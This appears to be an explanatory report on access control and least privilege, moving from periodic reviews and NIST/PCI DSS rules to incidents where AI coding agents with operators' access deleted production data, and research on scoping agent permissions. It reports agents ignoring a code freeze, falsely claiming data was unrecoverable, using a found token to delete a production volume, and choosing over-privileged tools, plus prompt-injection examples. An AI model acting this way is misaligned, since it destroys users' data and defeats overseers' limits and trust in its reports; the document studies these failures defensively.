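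Logs don't show access that nobody uses. If an engineer changed teams in January and never touched her old systems again, their logs won't show that she still has access, but a thief with her credentials could use it. In a *periodic access review*, a manager or system owner goes through a list of who holds which access and confirms or removes each entry.

Suppose a manager has to review access for ten engineers, each with 30 roles and group memberships. Many of the 300 names on his list mean nothing to him, and at ten seconds a line the review takes 50 minutes. He is likely to get complaints only if he removes access someone needs, so he approves all 300 lines and gets the same list again six months later.

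Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps unless the firm's culture supports them. Culture changes slowly, but a firm can improve the review itself sooner by showing reviewers when each person last used each role and by removing any role that nobody confirms. A warning before removal helps ensure that the on-call engineer doesn't lose access because a manager is on holiday.

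A shorter review list probably helps most. With three eligible roles and 40 engineers, the example firm has at most 120 lines to review, plus the shared role with the 48 everyday actions.

The firm can also test its reviewers by adding a few entries it knows are wrong. If managers approve four out of five, the review is probably catching only about a fifth of real errors.

Even if a firm reviews access carefully every six months, an engineer who changes teams at a random time keeps her old access for three months on average. The firm can shorten this period by reviewing her access when the personnel department records the transfer.

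### What NIST and PCI DSS require

Two NIST controls deal directly with access. AC-2 covers account management, and AC-6 covers least privilege. Each has numbered enhancements.

| Subject | NIST | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing people's access | Review accounts (AC-2) and the continuing need for privileges (AC-6, enhancement 7), at intervals the organisation sets | At least every six months. Managers must acknowledge that the access is still appropriate |
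| Reviewing programs' access | AC-2 also covers service accounts | At an interval based on the firm's own risk analysis |
| People who leave or change jobs | Notify account managers within a time the organisation sets (AC-2) | Guidance suggests checking access again when responsibilities change |
| Temporary access | Automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set time (AC-2, enhancement 2) | Guidance suggests considering privileged access management |
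| Logging | Log the use of privileged functions (AC-6, enhancement 9) | Log every action by anyone with administrative access, and every elevation of privileges |

NIST leaves the review intervals blank for each organisation to fill in. A firm could write "every five years" and satisfy the wording, although an assessor might object. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, has filled in some of the blanks. Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* lists FedRAMP's AC-2 intervals as monthly for privileged access and every six months for other access. FedRAMP launched new rules in June 2026, so those intervals may have changed. In *Identity and Access Management* (2026), FedRAMP asks providers to review "persistently" how non-user accounts authenticate.

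PCI DSS has required the reviews in the table since 31 March 2025; before that they were only best practice. It also requires firms to keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. A year is long enough to cover a typical breach that began with stolen credentials, if IBM is right that containing one takes roughly 246 days. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, the PCI council invited comments on the current version in June 2026, so details may change.

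AC-6 and the PCI DSS rules on assigning access limit access to what a person's job needs, but neither requires people to request powerful access each time they use it. A database engineer's job occasionally includes deleting databases, so a firm could give her that right permanently and confirm it every six months.

### Five measures and how they mislead

The firm can track its progress with five numbers:

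| Measure | Formula | At the start | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege-hours | Holders × hours each holds the privilege, per month | 29,200 | 30 |
| Share of changes made through pipelines | Changes applied by a pipeline ÷ all changes to production | 0 of 120 | 56 of 120, or 47% |
| Standing administrators | Number of identities with permanent administrator rights | 40 | 0 |
| Share of granted privileges used | Actions used in 90 days ÷ actions granted | 60 of 1,200, or 5% | 60 of 65, or 92%, just after the firm shrank the role |
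| Median time to access | Middle value of (time access began − time of request) | No wait | 1 minute |

The 30 privilege-hours leave out the pipeline's deployment role, which adds another 730. A team could also lower the figure by moving a dangerous action into the everyday role, whose hours the firm doesn't count, or by doing several unrelated jobs under one grant.

The pipeline share is accurate only if the log is complete. If 20 of the 64 changes made outside the pipeline went unrecorded, the share would appear to be 56 of 100 instead of 56 of 120. A team can also raise the share by splitting one pipeline change into five. The firm has to decide whether to count changes made through narrow tools as well, because including them raises the share to 105 of 120, or 88%.

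A count of administrators should include anyone who can make themselves one without review. If nobody holds the administrator role but three people can edit entitlements without review, the count is at least three. It should also include emergency accounts and the brokers' own accounts.

The 40 people together used 60 of the 65 actions, or 92%. The firm could raise this share to 100% by removing the other five, but they are in its recovery plan and it would need them in a disaster. Engineers who want to keep a permission can use it once every 90 days. The combined figure also hides how little each person may use. An engineer who uses ten of the 65 actions has a share of 15%.

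The median time to access hides long waits. Suppose a rule approves eight of the 15 monthly requests in a minute, and the other seven wait three hours for a person to approve them. The median is one minute, but the average is about 85 minutes. Requests that expire unanswered have no access time, so neither figure includes them. If managers judge approvers by the median, approvers can improve it by clicking "approve" without reading. The firm should also report the longest waits, the number of unanswered requests and how often engineers used the emergency route.

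## Incidents in which AI agents held an operator's access

The example firm's grants, logs and reviews all identify an operator by her credentials. When an engineer starts an AI coding agent on her laptop, the agent normally runs under her account, so it can read her files, run commands as her and use her keys. IAM can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own because both are signed with her key.

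The agent would therefore inherit her 48 permanent actions and, whenever she had an active grant, the dangerous actions in that grant. It could also use any old token it found in her files. One forgotten token with administrator rights amounts to 730 privilege-hours a month, about 24 times the 30 that all the engineers' grants now total.

Since July 2025, AI agents with broad operator access have deleted live data or systems at several companies. The people involved often disagree about how much the agent was to blame.

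### Replit, July 2025

Replit's AI agent builds and operates apps from a user's written instructions. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an app on Replit for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce one. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Replit kept development and live data in a single database at the time, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so the commands reached the live records.

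The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY (2025) reproduces his 18 July post reporting that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) says that he recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit recovered it. Both accounts could be true if he used Replit's own rollback function.

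Replit didn't dispute the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and announced automatic separation of development and live databases. According to NDTV (2025), he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The Stack called the episode a storm in a teacup and criticized Lemkin for believing what the agent told him about rollback.

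A human developer connected to the same database could also have emptied it. But a developer warned eleven times not to change anything would probably have stopped, and would probably have looked for a backup before saying the data was lost. The agent's false claim that the data was lost could have done more harm than the deletion, since SaaStr says it nearly prevented the recovery.

SaaStr now recommends giving agents production access only with "explicit, temporary authorization". That rule requires separate development and production databases. When Replit kept everything in one database, the agent needed access to live records to do its ordinary work. A separate credential for a development database would have stopped the deletion, and Replit has since adopted that design. According to Replit's documentation, the database address in the agent's sessions now points to the development copy.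 The agent reads live data through a read replica, a copy that it can't change.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report and Amazon's replies. Amazon also published its own statement.

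| Point | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system | A "brief" interruption to one service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| The agent's access | The same permissions as its operator | Users configure what Kiro may do, and by default it asks before acting |
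| Second approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Peer review is now mandatory for production access |
| Another event | A second outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

The two accounts are mostly compatible. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, so it could have been down for 13 hours without stopping anyone's systems. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. It told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence" and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

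The accounts of the second event are harder to reconcile. The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that something happened, perhaps to an internal system. Neither account is conclusive, because the Financial Times's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells both tools.

An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment. Amazon's explanation shows why the deletion was possible, but not why it was attempted. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to fix a test system, but an engineer repairing a live service would usually look for a smaller change first. If the report is right, the agent chose the drastic repair.

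Kiro asks for authorization by default, so the engineer should have had a chance to refuse the deletion. Neither side has explained whether the engineer turned that request off or approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the request was turned off. Either way, engineers who answer their own agent's prompts are approving their own requests.

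A role that didn't let Kiro delete the environment would have prevented the outage. Temporary access would not have, because the engineers wanted the agent to work on the live system at that moment. The effect of mandatory peer review depends on what the reviewer sees. A colleague asked to approve access for a repair to Cost Explorer would probably have agreed, as an approver would have in the S3 outage of 2017, but one shown the plan to delete the environment would have had a reason to object. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent.

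Amazon's leadership also set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). This push makes an agent more likely to receive a loosely configured role, whoever configured it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

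1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production data.

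The deletion took nine seconds. Crane believed it had also destroyed the backups, because Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes them. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old, and the next morning customers whose bookings were missing arrived at rental firms.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He calls this a confession, but the model generated it after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The deletion request is more informative, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits that did not indicate whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

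The agent's instructions also included a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The wording Crane quotes covers git, a tool for managing source code, so it didn't literally apply to a request to Railway. He concludes that such instructions are only advice to a model and that the hosting provider has to enforce the limits. The Replit agent's disregard of the freeze supports his conclusion.

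**What the token could do.** Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, disagrees and lists four kinds:

| Kind of token | What it reaches | Would it have allowed the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account, across all workspaces | Yes. The agent found one of these |
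| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if the production volume was in it |
| Project | One project, or a single environment within it | Only if it covered production |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has granted to an outside app | Only if the user had granted it |

Narrower tokens existed, although Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the most access. But the first three kinds differ in how much of the account they reach, not in which operations they allow. A project token that Crane had created to manage production's domains might still have been able to delete production's volume. He needed a token limited to domain operations, so that part of his complaint is still valid.

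**Delayed deletion.** Railway customers who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the waiting period applied only to the dashboard. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that it now covers API deletions too. An agent can still take a service offline by deleting its volume, but the owner has 48 hours to recover the data.

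Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover data from recent months, which matches the situation on 25 April, when Crane had only the old backup. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". These later reports are probably right, because Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. He didn't say in that post whether anything was missing, and the claim of a full recovery relies on Railway's account.

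Railway's recovery also casts doubt on the claim that the backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable on screen, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Customers couldn't have known they could rely on the disaster backups, and Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

The agent's search for a credential is more distinctive than any confusion between production and staging. An engineer who meets a wrong password in staging will normally ask a colleague for the right one. She is unlikely to search unrelated files for a token and then use it to delete storage that nobody asked her to touch. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference between production and staging, while an agent often doesn't. That is only partly convincing, since the GitLab engineer in 2017 knew the difference between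 his two servers and still emptied the wrong one.

The agent shortened the time between meeting an obstacle and deleting something, during which a colleague might have asked a human operator what she was doing. The nine seconds the deletion took matter less than the headlines suggest, because a person's deletion command runs just as quickly.

Giving the agent its own identity would not have been enough unless it also ran somewhere without access to Crane's files, one of which contained his token. A token that was limited to domains, or that had expired after the domain work, would have stopped the deletion. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it. Crane's suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so approval through a channel it can't use would be safer.

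Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service that uses short-lived tokens and allows only a fixed list of operations, and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" there. The claim covers only agents that use the service. Cursor's agent used a token from a file to bypass the dashboard and its safeguards, and another agent could bypass the new service the same way as long as such tokens remain on disk.

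### Three cases from July to October 2026

These cases rest on thinner evidence, but each adds a way for an agent to reach live data.

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. In July the developer connected the model Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, and gave it the live database's address as the "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties before use. Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared entirely because the outdated files Prisma rebuilt from didn't include them. Part of the content was restored from backups and other sources.

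A person could paste the wrong address into the same option, much as the engineer pasted `orders` instead of `orders-old`. Antipov recommends a separate test database, read-only access by default and confirmation before dangerous commands. Either of the first two would have prevented the incident. Confirmation might not have, because `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a harmless comparison and the approver would have had to recognise the address in one of its options.

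In September an agent cleaning up a test copy deleted 48,218 live files from a developer's computer in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *I broke something*. The developer had told it to leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that pointed to the live files, and the agent's clean-up followed them. An account with permission to write only to the test copy would have blocked the deletions. The story is based on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted.

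In the third case, an AI agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show that the broadcaster TV4 had commissioned. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributes this account to a newspaper's sources. The backup had also failed, so the producers have to edit the season again from raw footage. TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. As at Amazon, that explanation doesn't rule out the agent's involvement, because a person must have given it access.

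### User error or agent error

A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that PocketOS suffered an ordinary failure of access control, and that a careless contractor with the same token could have done the same damage. The commentary wrongly treats every Railway token as unlimited, but its argument doesn't depend on that. Amazon defended Kiro with a similar argument.

Both are right about what the access allowed, but less informative about how likely anyone was to use it that way. A firm that gives an engineer broad access relies partly on her habits of stopping when told, not using credentials she happens to find, and asking before deleting something outside her task. The Replit and PocketOS agents did none of these things. Access that is tolerable for an engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent that inherits it.

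Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Even at the same error rate, agents can cause more outages because they can make many more changes. The example firm's engineers still do 15 manual interventions a month. If each has a 0.1% risk of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one in a year is about 16%. If agents with the same access did ten times as many interventions, or 1,800 a year, the chance would be 1 − 0.999^1,800, or about 83%.

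The reported cases can't show which side is right about the rate of incidents, because nobody reports the days when an agent with broad access deleted nothing. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point suggests that many similar incidents go unpublished, but he gives no count, and his company sells products in this field.

Rose also argues that an agent needs its own account, minimal permissions and activity log. At the example firm, if an agent deleted something using an engineer's key, the log would list the deletion under her name, and the firm would have to rely on her memory and the agent's transcript to establish who sent the request. If the agent had its own account, its requests would be logged under its own name, and the firm could give it fewer permissions than the engineer who started it.

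## Limiting an AI agent's permissions to its task

Even if an agent has its own account, somebody has to decide what that account may do. Each engineer at the example firm has permission for the same 48 everyday actions, whatever she is working on. An agent could instead get a new set of permissions for each task.

### Tasks that arrive as text

Least privilege has always meant limiting permissions to the job at hand, but firms mostly grant them by role. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) attributes this to the time other people would have to spend changing a person's permissions for every task. If each of the example firm's 40 engineers does 20 small tasks a day, they do 16,800 tasks in a month of 21 working days. Choosing permissions for each task, at two minutes apiece, would take 560 hours a month. Engineers also start many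 tasks without writing them down, so nobody else could choose the permissions for those in advance.

An agent can't start until a person or program sends it a written task, so software can read the task and predict which permissions it needs. At a tenth of a second each, predictions for 16,800 tasks would take 28 minutes of computing. Noyan didn't time his own software, but he cites benchmarks of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for similar models.

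### Agents that choose the stronger tool

The firm could avoid these controls by giving the agent a broad role and telling it to use as little of that access as possible. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how models behave when they can choose how much access to use. They built 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three that had more power than the task needed. Any of the six could complete the task. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, while a stronger one writes directly to the employee database.

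Each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error on the first call but would have worked on the second. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 picked a stronger tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35 tasks. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another credential when one didn't work. Infrastructure tasks, which are the closest to production work, had some of the highest rates, such as 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

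The test is somewhat artificial because every ordinary tool recovered on the second call. In a real outage, the ordinary tool may stay broken, and using the stronger one may be reasonable. The measure is also lenient in one respect, because it does not count agents that tried each ordinary tool once and then used a stronger one without retrying.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably keep it from choosing more privilege than a task needs. After such training, one model's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. After training aimed directly at over-privileged choices, Qwen3-8B made fewer of them, but still did so in 27% of tasks.

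Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels lowered the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not lower it. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of a stronger tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked best, and raised the share of tasks one model completed without a stronger tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

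According to *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, models make a related mistake when a request involves several targets. They treat the request as needing a tool that acts across many resources, when they could use a single-target tool several times. An agent asked to restart three replicas might choose a tool that can restart all of them at once. Labels and instructions are easy to add and worth having, but the firm can rule out use of the stronger tool only by withholding it.

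### From task to credential in six steps

Noyan's design combines three sources of permissions, and a permission must pass all three. With an identity at the start and a credential at the end, the process has six steps:

1. **Separate identity.** The agent gets its own account and doesn't run under the engineer's.
2. **Role ceiling.** The firm sets the most that this kind of agent may ever hold.
3. **Predicted permissions.** A *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
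4. **Forbidden combinations.** Fixed rules remove a permission that would be dangerous alongside another.
5. **Credential issued.** The broker issues a short-lived credential for whatever is left, for example through a session policy.
6. **Credential withdrawn.** The broker ends the access when the task is finished or the time runs out.

For the first step, *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a new agent for every task and discarding it at the end. This protects later tasks against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. If the agent follows such an instruction, the effect ends with the task unless something the agent wrote carries it into the next one.

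Prompt injection is also the reason for the fourth step. An agent that can read private data, read text written by strangers and send messages outside the firm has everything an attacker needs to steal the data. An agent with only two of these abilities is much safer. In their proposal for *elastic least privilege*, Parkinson and colleagues apply the rule to every permission the agent has held since its session began. Otherwise, an agent could read private data, give up permission to read it, and then ask for permission to send messages while the data is still in its context.

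### Noyan's experiment

Noyan tested the approach on 600 tasks that a language model had written for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with the minimum permissions it needed, chosen from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. An independent expert who relabeled tasks agreed almost completely with the original labels. Noyan trained a small classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

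He gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have the highest weight, eight the middle and three the lowest, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

He then measured how much of the 31 each control removed, on average, over the 100 test tasks.

| Controls | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks left short of a needed permission |
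|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure overstates how well the controls worked, because it counts permissions they removed by mistake. A classifier that granted nothing would score 100%. The role ceiling added 0.2 percentage points to the classifier's result, all from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

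Comparing the design with an agent that holds all 15 permissions also overstates its benefit, because many firms already have roles. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling. It was also fairly precise, as the average task kept permissions with a weight of about 4.9, of which 0.53 was unnecessary.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using the classifier to block access in a real firm. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack permissions they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to be at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. The closest version used a fixed list instead of the classifier for external email, and 18% of tasks still lacked permissions they needed.

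Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that saw only six examples, granted too few permissions for 11% of tasks. But it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same setting. A firm that wants agents to finish their work might accept the extra permissions, but one that worries about theft might not.

Forbidding certain pairs of permissions added nothing because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the rules with the classifier switched off, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of a forbidden pair, but the role included both. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after the first,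 but he hasn't tested this.

### What synthetic tasks leave out

The 21% comes from only 100 test tasks, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 14% to 30%. A larger synthetic test would narrow that range but would not close more serious gaps.

No agent carried out the tasks, so the labels record only the permissions somebody expected each task to need. An agent repairing a production system may need different ones once it has seen the fault. All the tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier handles a task written by an attacker. Because the same six departments appear in the training and test tasks, the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs rather than how to work out which permissions a new request requires.

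The 15 permissions are coarse. "Read a database" covers all the data in every database, and it accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that the classifier still granted. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would help more than a better classifier. For production work, permissions also have to specify their target. If a classifier had correctly predicted "delete a database" for the engineer's task in the example firm, it would have scored perfectly, but she could still have deleted `orders`. It is unknown whether a classifier can choose among 65 actions on 25 databases as well as it can among 15 permissions.

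### Changing permissions during the task

A classifier that reads only the task can't use what the agent learns later. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that updates an agent's permissions as it works:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, which lists the tools the agent may call and with which inputs.
2. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
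3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, compares the two policies.
5. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent on Slack, so the policy has to widen to allow reading email and posting to Slack. This change needs approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows automatically to allow Slack messages only to that person. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the language model to propose a policy that permits forwarding, the solver identifies the change as a widening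 and the approver can refuse it.

Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to redirect an agent that handles email, banking, travel and Slack. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks either way. When the policy was written from the user's request and never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

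The approver in the main experiment accepted every widening, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the language model wrote the policies, not the protection the solver provides. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were widenings, so the reviewer had few to consider. Production repairs would probably need more widenings, because the fault often becomes clear only partway through the repair.

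*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that malicious tool results could loosen those policies during an update. The solver's check prevents the loosening as long as the approver refuses the change. It can't ensure that the initial policy is correct, since it only compares a new policy with the old one. If the initial policy is too broad, every later policy can be equally broad without anyone's approval.

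*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains a different design, *plan-then-execute*, which fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. One model writes the full plan, and a separate component carries it out, with access only to the tool for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the component can't send email while it is calculating. A hidden instruction can't add a step, but it can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. For example, a malicious sentence on a web page could end up in a summary that the agent emails to the chief executive.

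Plans also fail when something unexpected happens. The agent can write a new plan, but outside text it has already read could influence that plan. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a human check before any critical or irreversible action, such as writing to a production database.

Elastic least privilege adds an incentive for an agent to return access early. The agent starts with a small baseline and borrows more within limits set by its owner. More powerful permissions have shorter time limits, with 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the published example. The agent can see the penalty for holding access it isn't using and can return that access before the limit. In an invented task to fix a broken build, it holds write access for six minutes instead of the 20 that a fixed grant would have lasted. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a concept and have no results from real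 agents.

| Method | When it sets permissions | How they can widen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task classifier | Once, before the task | The user or another system grants more | 100 synthetic tasks |
| Plan-then-execute | For each step, from a fixed plan | A new plan | Argument and sample code |
| Progent | Before the task and after new information | Approval | Two benchmarks of attacks on agents |
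| Elastic least privilege | Whenever the agent asks | Automatically within the owner's limits, at a cost | An illustrative simulation |

The example firm could combine the classifier's narrow start with Progent's rule that any widening needs approval.

### Restarting a failed replica

Suppose the example firm sets up a repair agent. The agent's role ceiling allows ten actions on the replicas of the 25 databases, or 250 combinations of action and replica if each database has one replica. The ceiling includes restarting a replica and enlarging its disk, but not deleting anything, changing permissions or acting on a primary database.

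At 02:10 monitoring opens an incident: "Replica `orders-replica` has stopped copying from `orders`. Restart it and confirm that it catches up." The orchestrator, the program that hands tasks to agents, starts a new agent and sends the incident text to the classifier. The classifier predicts four permissions, and the broker compares them with the ceiling.

| Predicted permission on `orders-replica` | In the ceiling? | Result |
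|---|---|---|
| Look up its status | Yes | Granted |
| Read its error log | Yes | Granted |
| Restart it | Yes | Granted |
| Make it the new primary | No | Removed |

The broker then checks the forbidden combinations. A database's error log can contain customers' data and text that customers typed, so the firm classifies it as both private and untrusted. An agent that can read the log may not send anything outside the firm. This agent has no permission to send anything outside, so the broker issues a 15-minute credential that covers three of the 250 combinations.

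The agent restarts the replica, but the replica stops again within a minute, and the log shows that its disk is full. The agent tries to enlarge the disk, but AWS denies the request because the credential doesn't include that action. Nobody had foreseen that restarting a replica would require a larger disk. The action is within the ceiling but outside the task's permissions, so the broker asks the on-call engineer to approve it.

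The approver should see more than the agent's explanation, which could repeat an instruction that somebody planted in the log. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building the explanation from facts that the issuing system holds. The broker can show her the original task, the exact request to enlarge the disk from 200 to 300 GB, and the monitoring system's reading that the disk is full. Once she approves, the broker issues another credential for that one action.

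The agent enlarges the disk and restarts the replica. It then needs only to read the replica's status, so the broker renews that permission and lets the others expire. When the replica has caught up at 02:40, the broker withdraws the remaining permission. If the agent handled all nine of the month's replica restarts this way, it would hold access for about 4.5 hours a month instead of all 730.

If the log had shown damaged data, the agent would have needed to empty the replica and copy the database again, the same repair that went wrong at GitLab. The agent's permission ceiling does not allow deletion, so it would have stopped and left the work to the engineer.

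### Where task-based limits fall short

The replica task suits this method because it names one resource and one action. The method works less well for a task like "Find out why checkout is slow", which names neither. If a classifier predicts a broad set of permissions for that task, most of the benefit is lost, and if it predicts a narrow set, the agent is interrupted repeatedly. The firm could let the agent read widely and require approval for each change, but the agent would then encounter customer data and text written by outsiders.

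The firm's remaining manual work is 15 varied repairs a month, which are the hardest tasks to describe in advance. Permissions for routine tasks are easy to limit, but the firm already has pipelines and narrow tools for most of them. Task-based limits will therefore probably help most with work between these two extremes, where the goal is clear but the steps vary.

An attacker who can change the task's text can also change the agent's permissions. Noyan acknowledges that his classifier will grant too much if somebody tampers with the description, and Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest. At the example firm, monitoring might copy an error message into an incident, and a customer might be able to influence that message. The firm can have monitoring fill in fixed fields, such as the replica name and fault type, and keep free text away from the classifier. If tampered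 text still gets through, the role ceiling limits the damage, but in Noyan's test the ceiling alone left 72% of the weighted exposure.

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization. The attacker lacks the necessary permissions, but the agent has them and uses them on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*.

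The agent can also do harm with permissions it needs. It could restart `orders-replica` repeatedly during the busiest hour. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, as Crane intended, the agent could still have taken customers' sites offline by removing their domains. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent such cases. Rate limits and reversible actions work better here than narrower permissions, since the task requires the action.

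Harm can also build up across tasks that are each reasonable. If a support agent may read one customer's record per task, an attacker who submits 50,000 tasks can read 50,000 customers' records without exceeding the limit on any task. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on accumulated access one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. A firm can at least count the records an agent reads each day and stop the agent when the number is unusual.

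### The agent's first credential

A broker that issues credentials to agents must first identify the agent making the request. If the agent proves its identity with a key stored in a file, the firm still has a secret to protect, because another program or agent might find the key, much as Cursor's agent found Crane's token.

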